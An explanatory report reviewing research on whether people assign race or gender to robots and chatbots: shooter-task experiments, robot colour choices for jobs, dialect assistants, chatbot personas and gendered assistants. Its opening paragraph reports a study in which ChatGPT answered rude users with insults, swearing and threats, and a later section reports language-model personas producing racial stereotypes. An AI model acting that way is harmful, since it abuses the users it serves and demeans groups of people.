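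Language models have brought back retaliation, the response that raters liked least. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT responded to impoliteness with sarcasm and then, as the disputes went on, with insults, swearing and threats. In several cases it was ruder than the humans. The assistants of 2017 gave prewritten answers that their makers could replace within weeks, but a language model composes each answer anew, so its maker cannot fix the problem by rewriting a line.

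## Do people see robots as having a race?

Racist abuse was rare in the chatbot logs, but those chatbots had no visible bodies. People may take the colour of a humanoid robot's surface for a skin colour. Most people will name a race for such a robot if a researcher asks them to, but it is much less certain that they respond to it as they would to a person of that race. The best-known experiment found that they do, but a follow-up reproduced the result only in part, and even where a robot's colour affects how people respond, the reason may not be race.

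### How the shooter task works

The main evidence comes from the shooter task, which psychologists designed after a police shooting. New York officers looking for a suspect surrounded Amadou Diallo, a Black immigrant. When he reached for his wallet to show identification, they mistook it for a gun and fired about 40 shots. In Bartneck's podcast episode *Robots and Racism* (2019), the social psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran said the case led Joshua Correll to wonder whether the officers would have made the same mistake with a white man.

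In the task that Correll and colleagues published in 2002, participants play a police officer. A Black or white man appears on screen, holding a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet, a phone or a can. Participants have less than a second to press one key to shoot or another to hold fire. The software records which key they press and how quickly.

Shooter bias means that people are faster to shoot an armed man if he is Black and faster to hold fire on an unarmed man if he is white. It can also show up in errors, if people shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of the man's race depends on what he is holding. People usually respond faster to guns than to harmless objects, and they might respond more slowly to all dark figures because these are harder to make out, but neither difference would count as bias.

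*Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies that supports the general pattern. In Correll's research, Black Americans showed the bias about as strongly as white Americans. This suggests that knowing a stereotype can be enough to produce the bias, even in someone who doesn't believe it.

### A robot in two skin tones

Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Robots and racism*, added robots to the task. They recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, with the skin tones of a Black woman and a white woman from a photograph. In each picture, Nao held a gun or a harmless object. Half of the pictures showed the robot and the rest were Correll's original pictures of men. The American participants showed shooter bias towards both the men and the robots.

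The researchers also asked people what race the robots had. Bartneck told Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, that only 11% chose "Does Not Apply", although it was the first option on the list. He conceded that asking the question suggests that a robot could have a race, so the researchers relied more on reaction times.

The light robot in these pictures had a White person's skin tone instead of Nao's usual white plastic, so the experiment did not test whether people see the glossy white robots in laboratories and shops as White.

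Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, raised a different objection, that participants had answered questions about their attitudes to Black and white Americans before starting the task. Such questions can bring stereotypes to mind, an effect psychologists call priming, and participants may then have applied those stereotypes to robots they would otherwise have seen only as dark or light. Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up during the main part of the study, but the objection is about the questions asked beforehand.

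Ogunyale and colleagues ran an experiment without such questions. They showed 198 people videos of a black or a white Darwin-Mini, a robot about 27 centimetres tall, acting out happiness or anger. Participants recognised the black robot's anger 64% of the time and the white robot's 59%, and rated it as slightly more intense in the black robot (4.17 against 4.01 out of 5). A stereotype of Black people as angry would predict differences in this direction, but these are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that when nothing has primed people to think of race, they judge robots by what the robots do. However, the experiment had no primed group for comparison, so it cannot show that the lack of priming explains the result.

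Addison and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They repeated the shooter task with 106 Americans, removed the pictures of men, and asked about the robots' race only at the end, although participants still gave their own race in a background questionnaire at the start. The interaction between the robot's colour and the object remained (p = 0.008), so the attitude questions probably do not explain the 2018 result.

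But only half of the pattern reappeared. Participants took 6 or 7 milliseconds (about 1%) longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and were no more likely to shoot an unarmed dark robot by mistake than an unarmed light one.

### What happened when a brown robot joined

The second experiment by Addison and colleagues had 312 participants and added a brown robot. It also used two more models, InMoov and Robosapien, because the researchers expected people to find some robots more humanlike than others, but the participants did not. Each participant saw one model in all three colours. The table compares average reaction times, in milliseconds, to the dark and light robots. Shooter bias would make the numbers in the last two columns positive.

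| Robot | Colours shown | How much faster people shot the dark robot when armed | How much longer they took to spare the dark robot when unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao, first experiment | Dark, light | 0 | 6.5 |
| Nao, second experiment | Dark, brown, light | 1 | −3 |
| InMoov | Dark, brown, light | −10 | 0 |
| Robosapien | Dark, brown, light | −2 | 9 |

The interaction was no longer significant for the three models together (p = 0.073). Addison and colleagues wrote that introducing a new colour had removed the bias "entirely", and Scientific American also reported that it disappeared.

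That claim is too strong. People who saw Robosapien took significantly longer to spare the dark version than the light or brown one, the same effect Nao produced in the first experiment. The second experiment was also less sensitive and could easily have missed an effect of 6 milliseconds, because each participant saw every combination of colour and object 10 times, compared with 32 in the first, and only about 100 people saw Nao. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see two colours or three, so something other than the brown robot may have caused the change.

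Yogeeswaran offers several possible reasons why the brown robot reduced the bias, if it did. People may judge the dark robot partly by comparing it with the others, so adding a third colour changes how they see it. The brown robot may also have brought several ethnic groups to mind, with conflicting stereotypes. Or perhaps seeing a variety of robots makes people less inclined to think in terms of groups.

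The answers about race fit the first explanation best. In the first experiment, 47% of participants called the dark Nao Black. In the second, only 28% did, and 22% called it Latino or Hispanic. The share of participants who gave the robots any race also fell, from 86% to 75%.

The result is more surprising given a 2012 study, cited by Addison and colleagues, in which the bias against Black men persisted when the pictures also included Latino and Asian men. If people responded to robots exactly as they do to humans, adding a brown robot should not have made much difference. Either the bias towards robots is more fragile, or the second experiment failed to detect it.

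### Stereotyping robots as robots

Some researchers have looked for racial stereotyping of robots and found little. In *A Kind Apart*, Banks and Koban (2022) studied a humanoid robot with a dark or light skin tone and stereotypically male or female traits. According to Scientific American, they found that these features had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot, placing it in the category of "nonhuman agent".

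A face recognition experiment is consistent with this. In *Perceptual discrimination in the face perception of robots is attenuated*, white participants learned to tell white faces apart better than Black ones, a well-known effect, and were worst at telling robot faces apart. The researchers suggest that people may treat robots as a separate outgroup, but people also have little practice with robot faces, which could explain the result just as well.

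These findings do not necessarily contradict the shooter experiments, because a robot's colour could briefly bring a stereotype to mind without affecting what people later think of the robot. Barenbrock and colleagues (2024), in *All too White?*, found such a pattern when they had 100 people judge black and white versions of three robots: the humanoid Pepper, the wheeled robot Temi and a Kuka industrial robot. Colour affected results on the Implicit Association Test, which uses sorting speed to estimate how closely people associate two ideas. But it rarely affected people's stated opinions of the robots or how they said they would behave towards them.

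### Is it race or only colour?

Barenbrock and colleagues suspect that the robots' colours activated stereotypes about colour, not race. This is plausible, since people also associate white with cleanliness in cars and kitchens. If race were the reason, we would expect colour to matter more on a humanoid than on an industrial machine. They found no such difference, although a sample of 100 could have missed a modest one.

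In a survey described in Pacific Standard's *Racism May Extend to Robots*, Jeannice Louine, David May and colleagues found that participants seemed more afraid of black robots "just because they were black", and concluded that people extend their misperceptions of humans to machines. The same doubt applies here, since people might find a black machine more menacing than a white one for reasons unrelated to Black people.

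The best evidence that people see robots as having a race comes from an experiment by Friederike Eyssel, who described it in Bartneck's podcast. White Americans rated a lighter or a darker robot on its ability to make plans and feel emotions. Eyssel had expected the two robots' average ratings to differ, but they were similar. However, participants with strong prejudice against African Americans rated the darker robot differently from participants with little prejudice. This is hard to explain by colour alone, because a general dislike of dark objects should not depend on someone's views about African Americans. The experiment needs repeating, though, because the effect appeared only after dividing participants by their attitudes.

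Eyssel has also found bias between robots of the same colour. German participants all saw the same picture of a robot. Some read that it had a German name and came from Germany, and others that it had a Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. Participants rated the "German" robot as more capable and better designed. They may have seen the other robot as a Turkish person, or they may have thought less of Turkish engineering. The higher rating for design points to the second explanation.

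Speech can also give a robot an ethnicity. In *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, people listened to a small robot, Misty II, describe itself. They were very accurate at identifying it as American and moderately accurate at identifying it as Chinese. This shows that people recognize a robot's intended ethnicity, but not that they treat the robot accordingly.

### Comments on lifelike androids

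The argument that people see only colour is weaker when a robot looks almost exactly like a person. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (Strait, Sánchez Ramos et al., 2018) compared YouTube comments about three female androids that appear to be of different races, Bina48 (Black), Nadine (white) and Yangyang (Asian). Six assistants who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each comment was dehumanising, meaning sexually objectifying, racist or abusive. For comparison, they also judged comments on videos of three famous women.

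| Apparent race | Android | Dehumanising comments | Woman | Dehumanising comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | 42% | Beyoncé Knowles | 11% |
| White | Nadine | 18% | Cameron Diaz | 13% |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36% | Liu Wen | 17% |

Strait and colleagues concluded that people dehumanise robots more often if they look Black or Asian. The gap between Bina48 and Nadine is much too large to be due to chance, but race may not be the only cause, because the study used just one video of each android. Some viewers may have found Bina48 disturbing because it has no body. Comments on Yangyang were no more negative in tone than those on Nadine, though many of the comments on Yangyang were sexual.

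The comparison also depends on the definition of dehumanising, which included racial stereotypes. Commenters are more likely to use these about an android that looks Black or Asian than about one that looks white, so part of the gap could come from racist remarks rather than from a difference in other kinds of abuse. This hardly matters for whether people see these androids as having a race, since commenters who apply a racial stereotype to an android already see it as having one.

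The famous women received fewer dehumanising comments than the androids, and Beyoncé Knowles received the fewest of all. People who watch an interview with Knowles are often her fans, while few people who watch a video of Bina48 are fans of the robot. Her low count therefore does not mean that YouTube commenters are kinder to Black women than to white women.

### How a machine could have a race

In *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow (2019), who also co-wrote the 2018 shooter study, draws on the widely held position in the social sciences that race is a social relation. People sort one another into races by skin colour and hair, but also by accent, status and profession, and the categories differ between places and periods. Sparrow rejects the view that race is a matter of genes and ancestry, which would imply that a robot cannot have a race.

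If people assign race, they could assign it to machines too. Sparrow argues that robots would have a race under two conditions. People would have to identify them as, for example, White, Black or Asian, and the robots' racial features would have to shape people's behaviour much as racial features do between humans.

Sparrow's first condition is met if most people attribute a race to robots and there is significant consensus about which race goes with which appearance. The light Nao comes close, since about two-thirds of participants in both experiments by Addison and colleagues called it white. The dark Nao is less clear because fewer than half called it Black, although most of those who gave it a race did not see it as white. The second condition has much weaker support, since a delay of 6 milliseconds is minor compared with the effects of race on a person's life.

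One weakness is in the definition. Sparrow writes that having a race means being recognised as a member of a racialised group and also recognising oneself as one. Robots cannot yet recognise themselves this way, and Sparrow doesn't require it of them, suggesting only that very sophisticated robots might do it someday. A defender could reply that people treat a newborn baby as having a race even though it doesn't recognise itself as a member of any group. But unlike the robot, the baby will grow up to live with the consequences of being treated that way.

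Sparrow also argues that a robot modelled on a particular person must share that person's race, or it would fail to represent them. This argument seems to confuse depicting a race with having one. A portrait of a Black woman depicts her as Black, but few people would say the canvas is Black in the same sense. The distinction matters little to critics who object to expressive harm, because a depiction can insult a group whether or not the object has a race.

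Sparrow recognises that any object with a skin-like colour might change how people behave, and asks researchers to control for this. If such an object had the same effect as a robot, race would be a poor explanation, though engineers would still have good reason to think about colour. Addison and colleagues suggest repeating the shooter task with blue, green and truly black robots. If people hesitated just as long before sparing a navy-blue Nao, darkness would be a better explanation than race.

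Sparrow also proposes letting people describe robots in their own words to see whether they mention race. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) did something similar by asking 1,038 Americans to explain their choice of robot colour for various jobs. Only 1.2% of the 4,146 explanations mainly concerned identity or social groups. Another 10.2% concerned the robot's nature as a machine, and some of these said that robots should not have human skin tones. People who raised this objection had presumably noticed that the colours looked like skin. Explanations about the robot's nature as a machine became more common as the robots became more humanlike, which suggests that a robot's shape affects how people interpret its colour.

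### From American screens to real robots

Most of these experiments used American participants and pictures of robots. Lionel Obadia, the anthropologist who thinks scholars make too much of robots' colour, has watched people interact with real robots in Europe and Asia. He told Scientific American that race did not emerge as a significant factor in those interactions, and that results from images and online questionnaires may not hold for physical robots. He also objects that American ideas about race dominate the discussion, so findings from the United States may not apply elsewhere.

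Sparrow's theory can accommodate much of this. If racial categories vary from place to place, the same robot could have a race in Texas and none in Lyon. Sparrow also prefers experiments with real robots in ordinary settings, and warns that online participants' responses may not reliably show how people respond in those settings.

Christoph Bartneck, who led the 2018 study, is now among those urging caution, although reviewers had accused the study of sensationalism. He says nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words on the 5,000-word paper, mostly about its terminology rather than its method. He told Ackerman that such treatment discourages other researchers from studying the subject, which may be one reason so few have tried to repeat the experiment.

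Obadia's fieldwork is evidence against large and obvious effects, such as people openly avoiding a robot because of its colour. But an observer could not detect a delay of a few milliseconds, and people may not voice a racial thought in front of a researcher. A more basic difficulty is that most humanoid robots have white surfaces, so an anthropologist has had few chances to see how people treat a dark one.

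## Does a robot's colour or a chatbot's identity decide which work it is given?

People prefer lighter robots in hospitals and accept dark ones more readily on building sites. This may reflect racial stereotypes, but concerns about dust and hygiene would lead to some of the same choices. Chatbots are a useful comparison because those concerns don't apply to them, but the results are mixed. In one experiment a Black sales bot got the best ratings, while in two others speakers of African American English preferred written answers in standard English.

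### Four workplaces and six colours

In their first experiment, He and colleagues showed 421 Americans four empty workplaces: a construction site, a hospital, a home where the robot would tutor, and a sports field. For each workplace, participants chose from six drawings of the same robot, four in skin tones and two in silver or teal. Each participant saw robots at only one of five levels of human-likeness, from an immobile machine without limbs to a figure with a full human outline. The sample was split about equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white participants. The table gives the share of choices that went to each colour.

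| Robot | Construction | Sports | Tutoring | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8.8% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Medium | 7.8% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Brown | 11.9% | 15.2% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Dark | 19.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Silver | 23.0% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 21.5% |
| Teal | 29.5% | 24.2% | 30.6% | 23.6% |

The researchers compared the jobs using statistical models that left out the silver and teal choices. Their main result is that the odds of choosing the light robot over the other skin-toned robots were 4.43 times as high in the hospital as on the construction site, after adjusting for factors such as age and attitudes to robots. The unadjusted percentages give a similar figure. In the hospital, the four skin-toned robots made up 54.8% of choices and the light one 27.9%, so the odds of choosing it were 27.9 to 26.9, or 1.04. On the construction site, the skin-toned robots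 made up 47.5% and the light one 8.8%, so the odds were 8.8 to 38.7, or 0.23. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.6. The light robot's share of the skin-toned choices was 51% in the hospital and 19% on the construction site, or about 2.7 times as large in the hospital.

The preference for light robots was just as strong for tutoring, with an odds ratio of 4.99. The sports field did not differ significantly from the construction site for any colour.

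Participants chose the silver or teal robot about half the time, which complicates the pattern. The light robot was more popular than both of them only in the hospital.

Only 17.1% of white participants chose the light robot for the hospital, compared with 37.9% of Asian, 35.8% of Latino and 21.0% of Black participants. This doesn't fit the simplest racial explanation, that white participants reserve skilled work for robots that look like them. Among skin-toned choices, moving from the construction site to the hospital roughly doubled the odds of a light robot for white participants, but multiplied them by nearly eight for Black participants. Each group made only about 45 to 60 skin-toned choices per workplace, so the gap between those two increases could be due to chance. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they described these differences between groups but did not directly test whether a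 participant's race changes the effect of the job.

If people were responding to race, we might also expect the job to matter more when the robots looked more human. Human-likeness had no significant effect in the models, but the paper emphasises a peak in the hospital results, where about 42% of participants chose the light robot at the middle level of human-likeness. It suggests that such robots look human enough to make people think of race but not human enough to be unsettling. However, each level had only about 84 participants, and the peak is just one of many points on the graph. The published model is not a good test of the idea either, because it checks whether human-likeness made a colour more or less popular across all four jobs, not whether it widened the difference between jobs.

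### Adding a person to the picture

The second experiment used the same workplaces and robots with 617 new participants, but each picture now included a human professional. The professional's race matched an American stereotype about the job in two of the four pictures, but not in the other two. The stereotypical match was a Latino builder, a white hospital worker, an Asian tutor or a Black sports professional. He and colleagues recorded how often participants chose the robot whose skin tone matched the professional's, such as choosing the brown robot after seeing a Latino builder.

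The odds of a matching choice were 5.93 times as high with typical professionals as with atypical ones. The paper also says participants were "5.93 times more likely" to choose a matching robot, which confuses odds with probability. He and colleagues report the percentages in a companion paper on the same experiments. They were 19.2% with typical professionals and 6.9% with atypical ones, so a matching choice was 2.8 times as likely with typical professionals.

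Even 2.8 is a poor measure of how much the person in the picture influenced the choice, because the matching colours differ between the two conditions. In the hospital, a white professional matches the light robot, which 27.9% of people chose when the picture was empty. A Latino professional matches the brown robot, which only 7.6% chose when the picture was empty. People who ignored the professional would therefore still pick the matching robot more often in the typical condition.

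In the first experiment, participants chose robot colours that match typical professionals about 17% of the time and colours that match atypical ones about 8% of the time, averaged over the four jobs. (The companion paper lists different atypical professionals for two jobs, a Black hospital worker and a Latino tutor, which would lower the 8% to 7%.) When the pictures included a professional, the figures were 19% and 7%. Most of the gap therefore existed even without people in the pictures.

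The professionals may still have had some influence. Among skin-toned choices, the share that matched a typical professional rose from about 35% to roughly 41%. The effect may occur mainly on the sports field, where the researchers report that people chose dark robots clearly more often after seeing a Black professional. But on the construction site, people chose light robots no more often after seeing a white builder than after seeing a Latino one. A fairer test would keep the colour and the workplace the same, such as by comparing how often people choose a brown robot for the construction site after seeing a Latino builder, a white builder or nobody.

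The paper also reports that adding people to the pictures reduced the choice of skin-toned robots by 91–95%. This figure can't be the drop in their share of choices, because the totals in the companion paper imply that the share fell from about 50% to 46%.

### Dirt, cleanliness or race?

He and colleagues used a Google language model to sort the participants' written explanations into types. The model agreed with human coders on 83% of a test sample. Of the explanations, 52% were functional, meaning the colour seemed durable, easy to see or right for the workplace. Another 22% were about how the robot would make people feel, compared with the 1.2% about identity. Each explanation received a single label, so an answer that mentioned race only in passing would not count towards the 1.2%.

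The researchers suspect that many of the practical reasons people gave hide a stereotype, perhaps even from the people themselves. They point out that the professionals in the second experiment changed people's choices but hardly changed the kinds of reasons people gave. This is weak evidence. The professionals changed the choices only a little, so we would expect the reasons to stay much the same whether or not they were sincere.

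Participants may instead have chosen colours for the practical reasons they gave. One chose a dark robot for the construction site because it would show less dirt, and another wanted a white one in the hospital so that staff could spot contamination. A third described the brown robot as orange and thought builders would see it easily, which suggests that this person did not see the colour as skin. The experiment also offered no dark colours other than skin tones, so anyone who wanted a dark robot for practical reasons had to choose one that looked brown or Black.

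But concern about dirt does not explain the tutoring results. A tutor in someone's living room has no special need for hygiene, yet participants preferred light robots as strongly there as in the hospital. Even in the hospital, only 6.8% of explanations were mainly about cleanliness. Far more people said that the robot looked approachable (30%) or professional (29%). A racial stereotype could more easily influence these vaguer judgements, but they could also have other causes. He and colleagues cite marketing research in which dark products seem more durable and light ones easier to use. A few participants did state a stereotype openly, such as one who chose a dark robot for the sports field, saying that most athletes are Black.

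It would help to separate the two explanations if people could also choose robots in light and dark shades that no human skin has, such as pale green and navy. If people want to hide dirt, they should choose navy as often as dark brown for the construction site. Researchers have proposed a similar check for the shooter experiments.

A better test would vary the status of the job and keep the need for hygiene the same. Participants could choose one robot to work as a doctor and another to clean the same ward. Anyone concerned with cleanliness should want a light robot for both jobs, while someone influenced by stereotypes about who does which work would be more likely to choose a darker robot to do the cleaning.

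### Chatbots with a racial identity

Racial mirroring means giving an agent the same apparent race as its user. Yuting Liao and Jiangen He, who later led the robot experiments, tested it in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations* (2020), using a counselling chatbot that could take on personas of different races. They randomly assigned 212 people to a mirroring, non-mirroring or control group. Mirroring affected how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they felt disclosing things and whether they wanted to continue. According to *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), closeness and satisfaction were higher when the chatbot shared the user's race, and African American participants had the strongest preference for a chatbot of their own race.

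The robot experiment did not show the same pattern. Black participants often chose the dark robot for the construction site (31.8%), but only 2.9% chose it for the hospital, compared with 8.6% of white participants. The results may differ because someone talking about their own problems may hope that a counsellor of the same race will understand them, whereas a hospital robot has to suit everybody who goes there. A drawing of a robot in a skin tone also conveys much less of an identity than a chatbot persona does.

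In *I'm Only Human?* (2023), Nicole Davis, Vanessa Perry and three colleagues had people haggle with a sales bot over the price of a holiday rental. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023) explains that the bots were identical except for the colours of a cartoon avatar, which made it look Black, white or Asian. Participants rated the Black bot the most competent, the warmest and the most human, and were more satisfied after dealing with it. The researchers had expected it to get the worst ratings.

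The University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* reports that, when asked about racial groups before the negotiation, these participants tended to describe Black people as less competent than white or Asian people. Davis attributes the result to expectation violation, in which people who expect little from someone are especially impressed when that person does well. Perry adds that participants may have taken the bot for the property's owner, a role in which they did not expect to meet a Black person.

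Expectation violation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after their original prediction had failed. The questions about racial groups may also have influenced the ratings, since someone who has just called Black people less competent may rate a Black bot generously to avoid looking prejudiced. To test these explanations, researchers could leave out the questions for half the participants and have the bot perform badly for some participants. If expectation violation is the cause, a Black bot that performs badly should get no bonus, and the bonus should shrink as Black bots become more common.

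How people negotiated matters more to a company than their ratings, but the paper's abstract reports only "some evidence" of more favourable behaviour. *We're Only Human* (Olsen, Perry and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar live negotiation with 441 participants that measured opening offers, duration and outcomes as well as the customers' emotions.

The sales-bot result does not contradict the robot experiments, because haggling with a bot is different from choosing one for a job. People might pass over a dark robot for hospital work but still think highly of it after it had served them well. But if hospitals bought robots based on first impressions, patients would seldom have the chance to be impressed by a dark one.

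### Assistants that use African American English

A text chatbot without an avatar can still signal race through dialect. African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation, and most of its speakers are Black Americans. A company might use it hoping that customers who speak it will feel more comfortable.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 speakers of African American English. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each video, an assistant suggested answers in either standard English or African American English, and participants could accept a suggestion or rely on their own memory. A language model wrote the assistants' sentences, and other people checked that the dialect was recognisable.

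Participants favoured the assistant that used the standard dialect over the one that used their own, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They accepted its suggestions very slightly more often (0.12 standard deviations). They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, by about 0.2 standard deviations each. The gap was larger (0.44) when they had to say which assistant they preferred. These figures exclude about 100 participants who did not notice the intended difference in language.

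In their comments, some participants said the dialect assistant sounded unintelligent or could not speak "proper English", which repeats an old prejudice against the dialect. Others thought it mocked Black people, and one disliked the idea of programmers who weren't Black making an AI talk this way. Both groups preferred the standard assistant, so the ratings alone can't show how much of the preference comes from prejudice. Some participants liked the dialect assistant, and about 9% of comments described it as relatable.

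The same experiment included 487 people who use queer slang, and compared an assistant that used it with one that didn't. They had a stronger sense of dealing with someone when the assistant used slang, but they also found it more frustrating, and on average they preferred neither version. A minority way of speaking therefore does not always put an assistant at a disadvantage.

How a chatbot sounds may matter more than its wording. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked students who regularly use African American English to rate ready-made conversations in which a chatbot worked in customer service, sales, healthcare, teaching or companionship. In writing, the standard English version scored best on every measure, and its lead was especially clear for trustworthiness and fit with its role. Ratings tended to fall as the chatbot used more dialect.

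In speech, however, raters gave the highest scores to the chatbot that combined an African American voice with standard wording. It scored higher than a standard voice reading the same words, including on suitability for the role and on how much the raters wanted to use it. With the African American voice, wording that included a little dialect also scored fairly well, but a lot of dialect lowered the scores.

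Only 12 people rated the written chatbots and eight the spoken ones. The researchers created each voice from a recording of one person, so the raters may simply have liked one speaker better than the other. The written dialect was also a poor imitation. The models mostly changed spellings to suggest pronunciation, and raters commented that the result often sounded like a young man, although the persona was a middle-aged woman. A more accurate written dialect might get higher ratings.

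If the spoken result holds up, it suggests that these listeners are happy for a service agent to sound Black and mainly dislike text in which a model overdoes the dialect. An experiment by Nass and Brave, described in *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS*, found that people trusted an agent less when its voice and words did not match the apparent race of its face.

### When the model plays the part

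The sales bots behaved identically whatever the colour of their avatars. Telling a language model to be a Black or an Asian assistant, however, may change what it says. Meta did something like this in 2023 with Liv, an AI profile that called itself a "proud Black queer momma of two" and talked about its mother's collard greens and fried chicken. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the profile spread widely online in 2025, that critics called it a caricature and that Meta shut it down.

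Wang and colleagues gave three small language models personas with a race, gender, age and income, then had them fill in psychological questionnaires. The instructions did not mention any stereotype. In all three models, Asian male personas scored 5 to 12 points higher than otherwise identical white male personas on a scale of submissive behaviour that runs from 16 to 80. Black male personas scored as more aggressive than white male personas in two of the models, but not in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. In one of the two models that showed this gap, much of it arose because the white personas scored unusually low.

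A company that asks only for an Asian assistant could therefore get a more deferential one, which would give the agent a lower rank as well as a race. The questionnaires don't show that this happens in conversation, because a model that gives submissive answers may not defer more to users. Larger models may also behave differently.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions. Some disliked chatbots that announced their race, but still expected the answers to reflect a particular culture. Those users would probably have objected to Liv's mention of collard greens, and might have been disappointed by a Black persona that answered exactly like a white one.

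## Do these designs entrench inequality between people?

Two experiments give only limited support to the claim that gendered service agents change how people treat one another. In one, using a female assistant did not make people significantly more likely to choose a woman as their next assistant. In the other, cartoons of female robots slightly shifted young children's ideas about who should do which job, but the researchers tested the children just minutes later. Some critics think a design can wrong people through the message it conveys, whether or not it has such effects.

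### What critics predict

*Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism* (Elder, 2022) summarises several predictions from UNESCO's 2019 report. Female assistants might teach people that women are docile helpers who respond to a blunt command. Users might get used to ordering women's voices about, or become more tolerant of sexual harassment. Communities that do not share Western gender stereotypes might pick them up along with the technology. Assistants also often make silly mistakes, and users might see these as a woman's mistakes, like those of a "dumb secretary".

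Elder describes the report's concerns about these effects as speculation. Some recent criticism also lacks evidence of how the designs affect users. For example, *Gender Bias in Voice Assistants* (Kramny, 2026) concludes that assistants reinforce stereotypes, but it analyses only how they talk and how developers build them.

Elder warns against assuming that habits people form with machines carry over to other people, and compares the question to the long dispute over violent video games. Researchers have struggled to show that these games make players violent, though many people find it obvious. Players know they are in a game, just as people who shout at a smart speaker know it is a machine. Elder also cites the philosopher D. E. Wittkower, whose young daughter learned to add the word "soundtrack" when she asked Alexa for songs from her favourite films. People who learn tricks like this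 are learning how to talk to a machine, and may not talk to people the same way.

### A card game with Jennifer and Charles

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, tested spillover with a delegation game. In each round, a player faced 35 cards. A green card was worth 10 tokens, a blue one 24 and a red one 40, at 10 cents per token, and the rest were worth nothing. The player could always see the green card but had to search for the others.

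Players who searched for themselves chose their own probability of success, E, and paid 25E² tokens for it. If they succeeded, they saw every card and could take the red one; otherwise, they had to take the green one. Their expected payoff was therefore 40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E², which reaches its maximum of 19 tokens when E is 0.6.

Players could instead delegate the search to an assistant, which cost nothing. The assistant always took the blue card (24 tokens), not the red one, after succeeding, and the green card (10 tokens) after failing. An assistant with a success rate of e therefore earned the player 24e + 10(1 − e) tokens on average. This equals 19 when e is 9/14, so delegating paid better on average if the assistant succeeded more than about 64% of the time.

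The assistant succeeded 80% of the time in one block of ten rounds and 60% in the other. Delegating earned an average of 21.2 tokens in the 80% block, 2.2 more than searching, and 18.4 in the 60% block, only 0.6 tokens (6 cents) less than searching. Delegating was also safer, because it left a player with either 24 tokens or 10, while searching at the best level left either 31 or 1 after paying for the search. A cautious person could therefore sensibly delegate even in the 60% block.

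Each of the 660 participants had either a virtual or a human assistant. The assistant was called Jennifer, called Charles or given no name. The human assistants' results were recorded from real people who had played earlier. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, participants learned the assistant's success rate at the start of each block. They therefore did not need to guess the assistant's ability from the name. The table shows how often participants delegated.

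| Assistant | Jennifer | Charles | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, 60% success | 62.4% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| Human, 60% success | 53.9% | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| Virtual, 80% success | 69.6% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| Human, 80% success | 69.4% | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Participants delegated more to virtual assistants than to human ones. When the assistant was good, having a name seemed to increase delegation to human assistants but reduce it to virtual ones. When the assistant was poor, participants delegated more to Charles than to Jennifer if the assistants were human, but more to Jennifer if they were virtual. This doesn't fit the idea that people simply apply their stereotypes of women and men to machines.

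The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report most of them as statistically significant, but their p-values are about what we would get by treating each person's ten choices as if they came from ten different people. The choices are not independent, because someone who delegates once is likely to do it again. The paper's regressions account for this. In the full sample, they show no effect of a name on delegation to virtual assistants that is significant at the 5% level. For human assistants, they show one such effect, but only in a supplementary analysis, where people delegated to the poor Charles about 10 percentage points more often than to the poor assistant with no name.

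Only women showed significant effects. They delegated to the poor virtual assistant 13 percentage points less often when it was named Charles than when it had no name, and to good human assistants about 17 points more often when those had a name, whether male or female. But in the cooperation game, both men and women favoured bots labelled female. Players in that game knew almost nothing else about their partners, whereas Yang and colleagues told participants how often the assistant would succeed.

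These choices also cost participants less than the paper suggests. It gives the best expected earnings per round as $2.10 with the poor assistant and $3.40 with the good one, but its own formula gives $1.90 and $2.12. Depending on their group, participants earned between $1.65 and $1.73 with the poor assistant and between $1.85 and $1.94 with the good one.

### Choosing a person after using a machine

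The second experiment tested spillover. A new group of 637 people played ten rounds with a virtual assistant that succeeded 60% or 80% of the time. The assistant was again named Jennifer, named Charles or left unnamed. Participants then chose one of four human assistants, called Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas and Richard, for ten more rounds. They knew that all four succeeded 80% of the time, so only the names distinguished them. The table shows the share of participants who chose a woman.

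| Virtual assistant used first | All participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer, 60% success | 63.1% | 52.5% | 69.8% |
| Charles, 60% success | 69.6% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| No name, 60% success | 63.3% | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| Jennifer, 80% success | 68.3% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Charles, 80% success | 65.0% | 54.8% | 70.7% |
| No name, 80% success | 60.4% | 56.2% | 63.8% |

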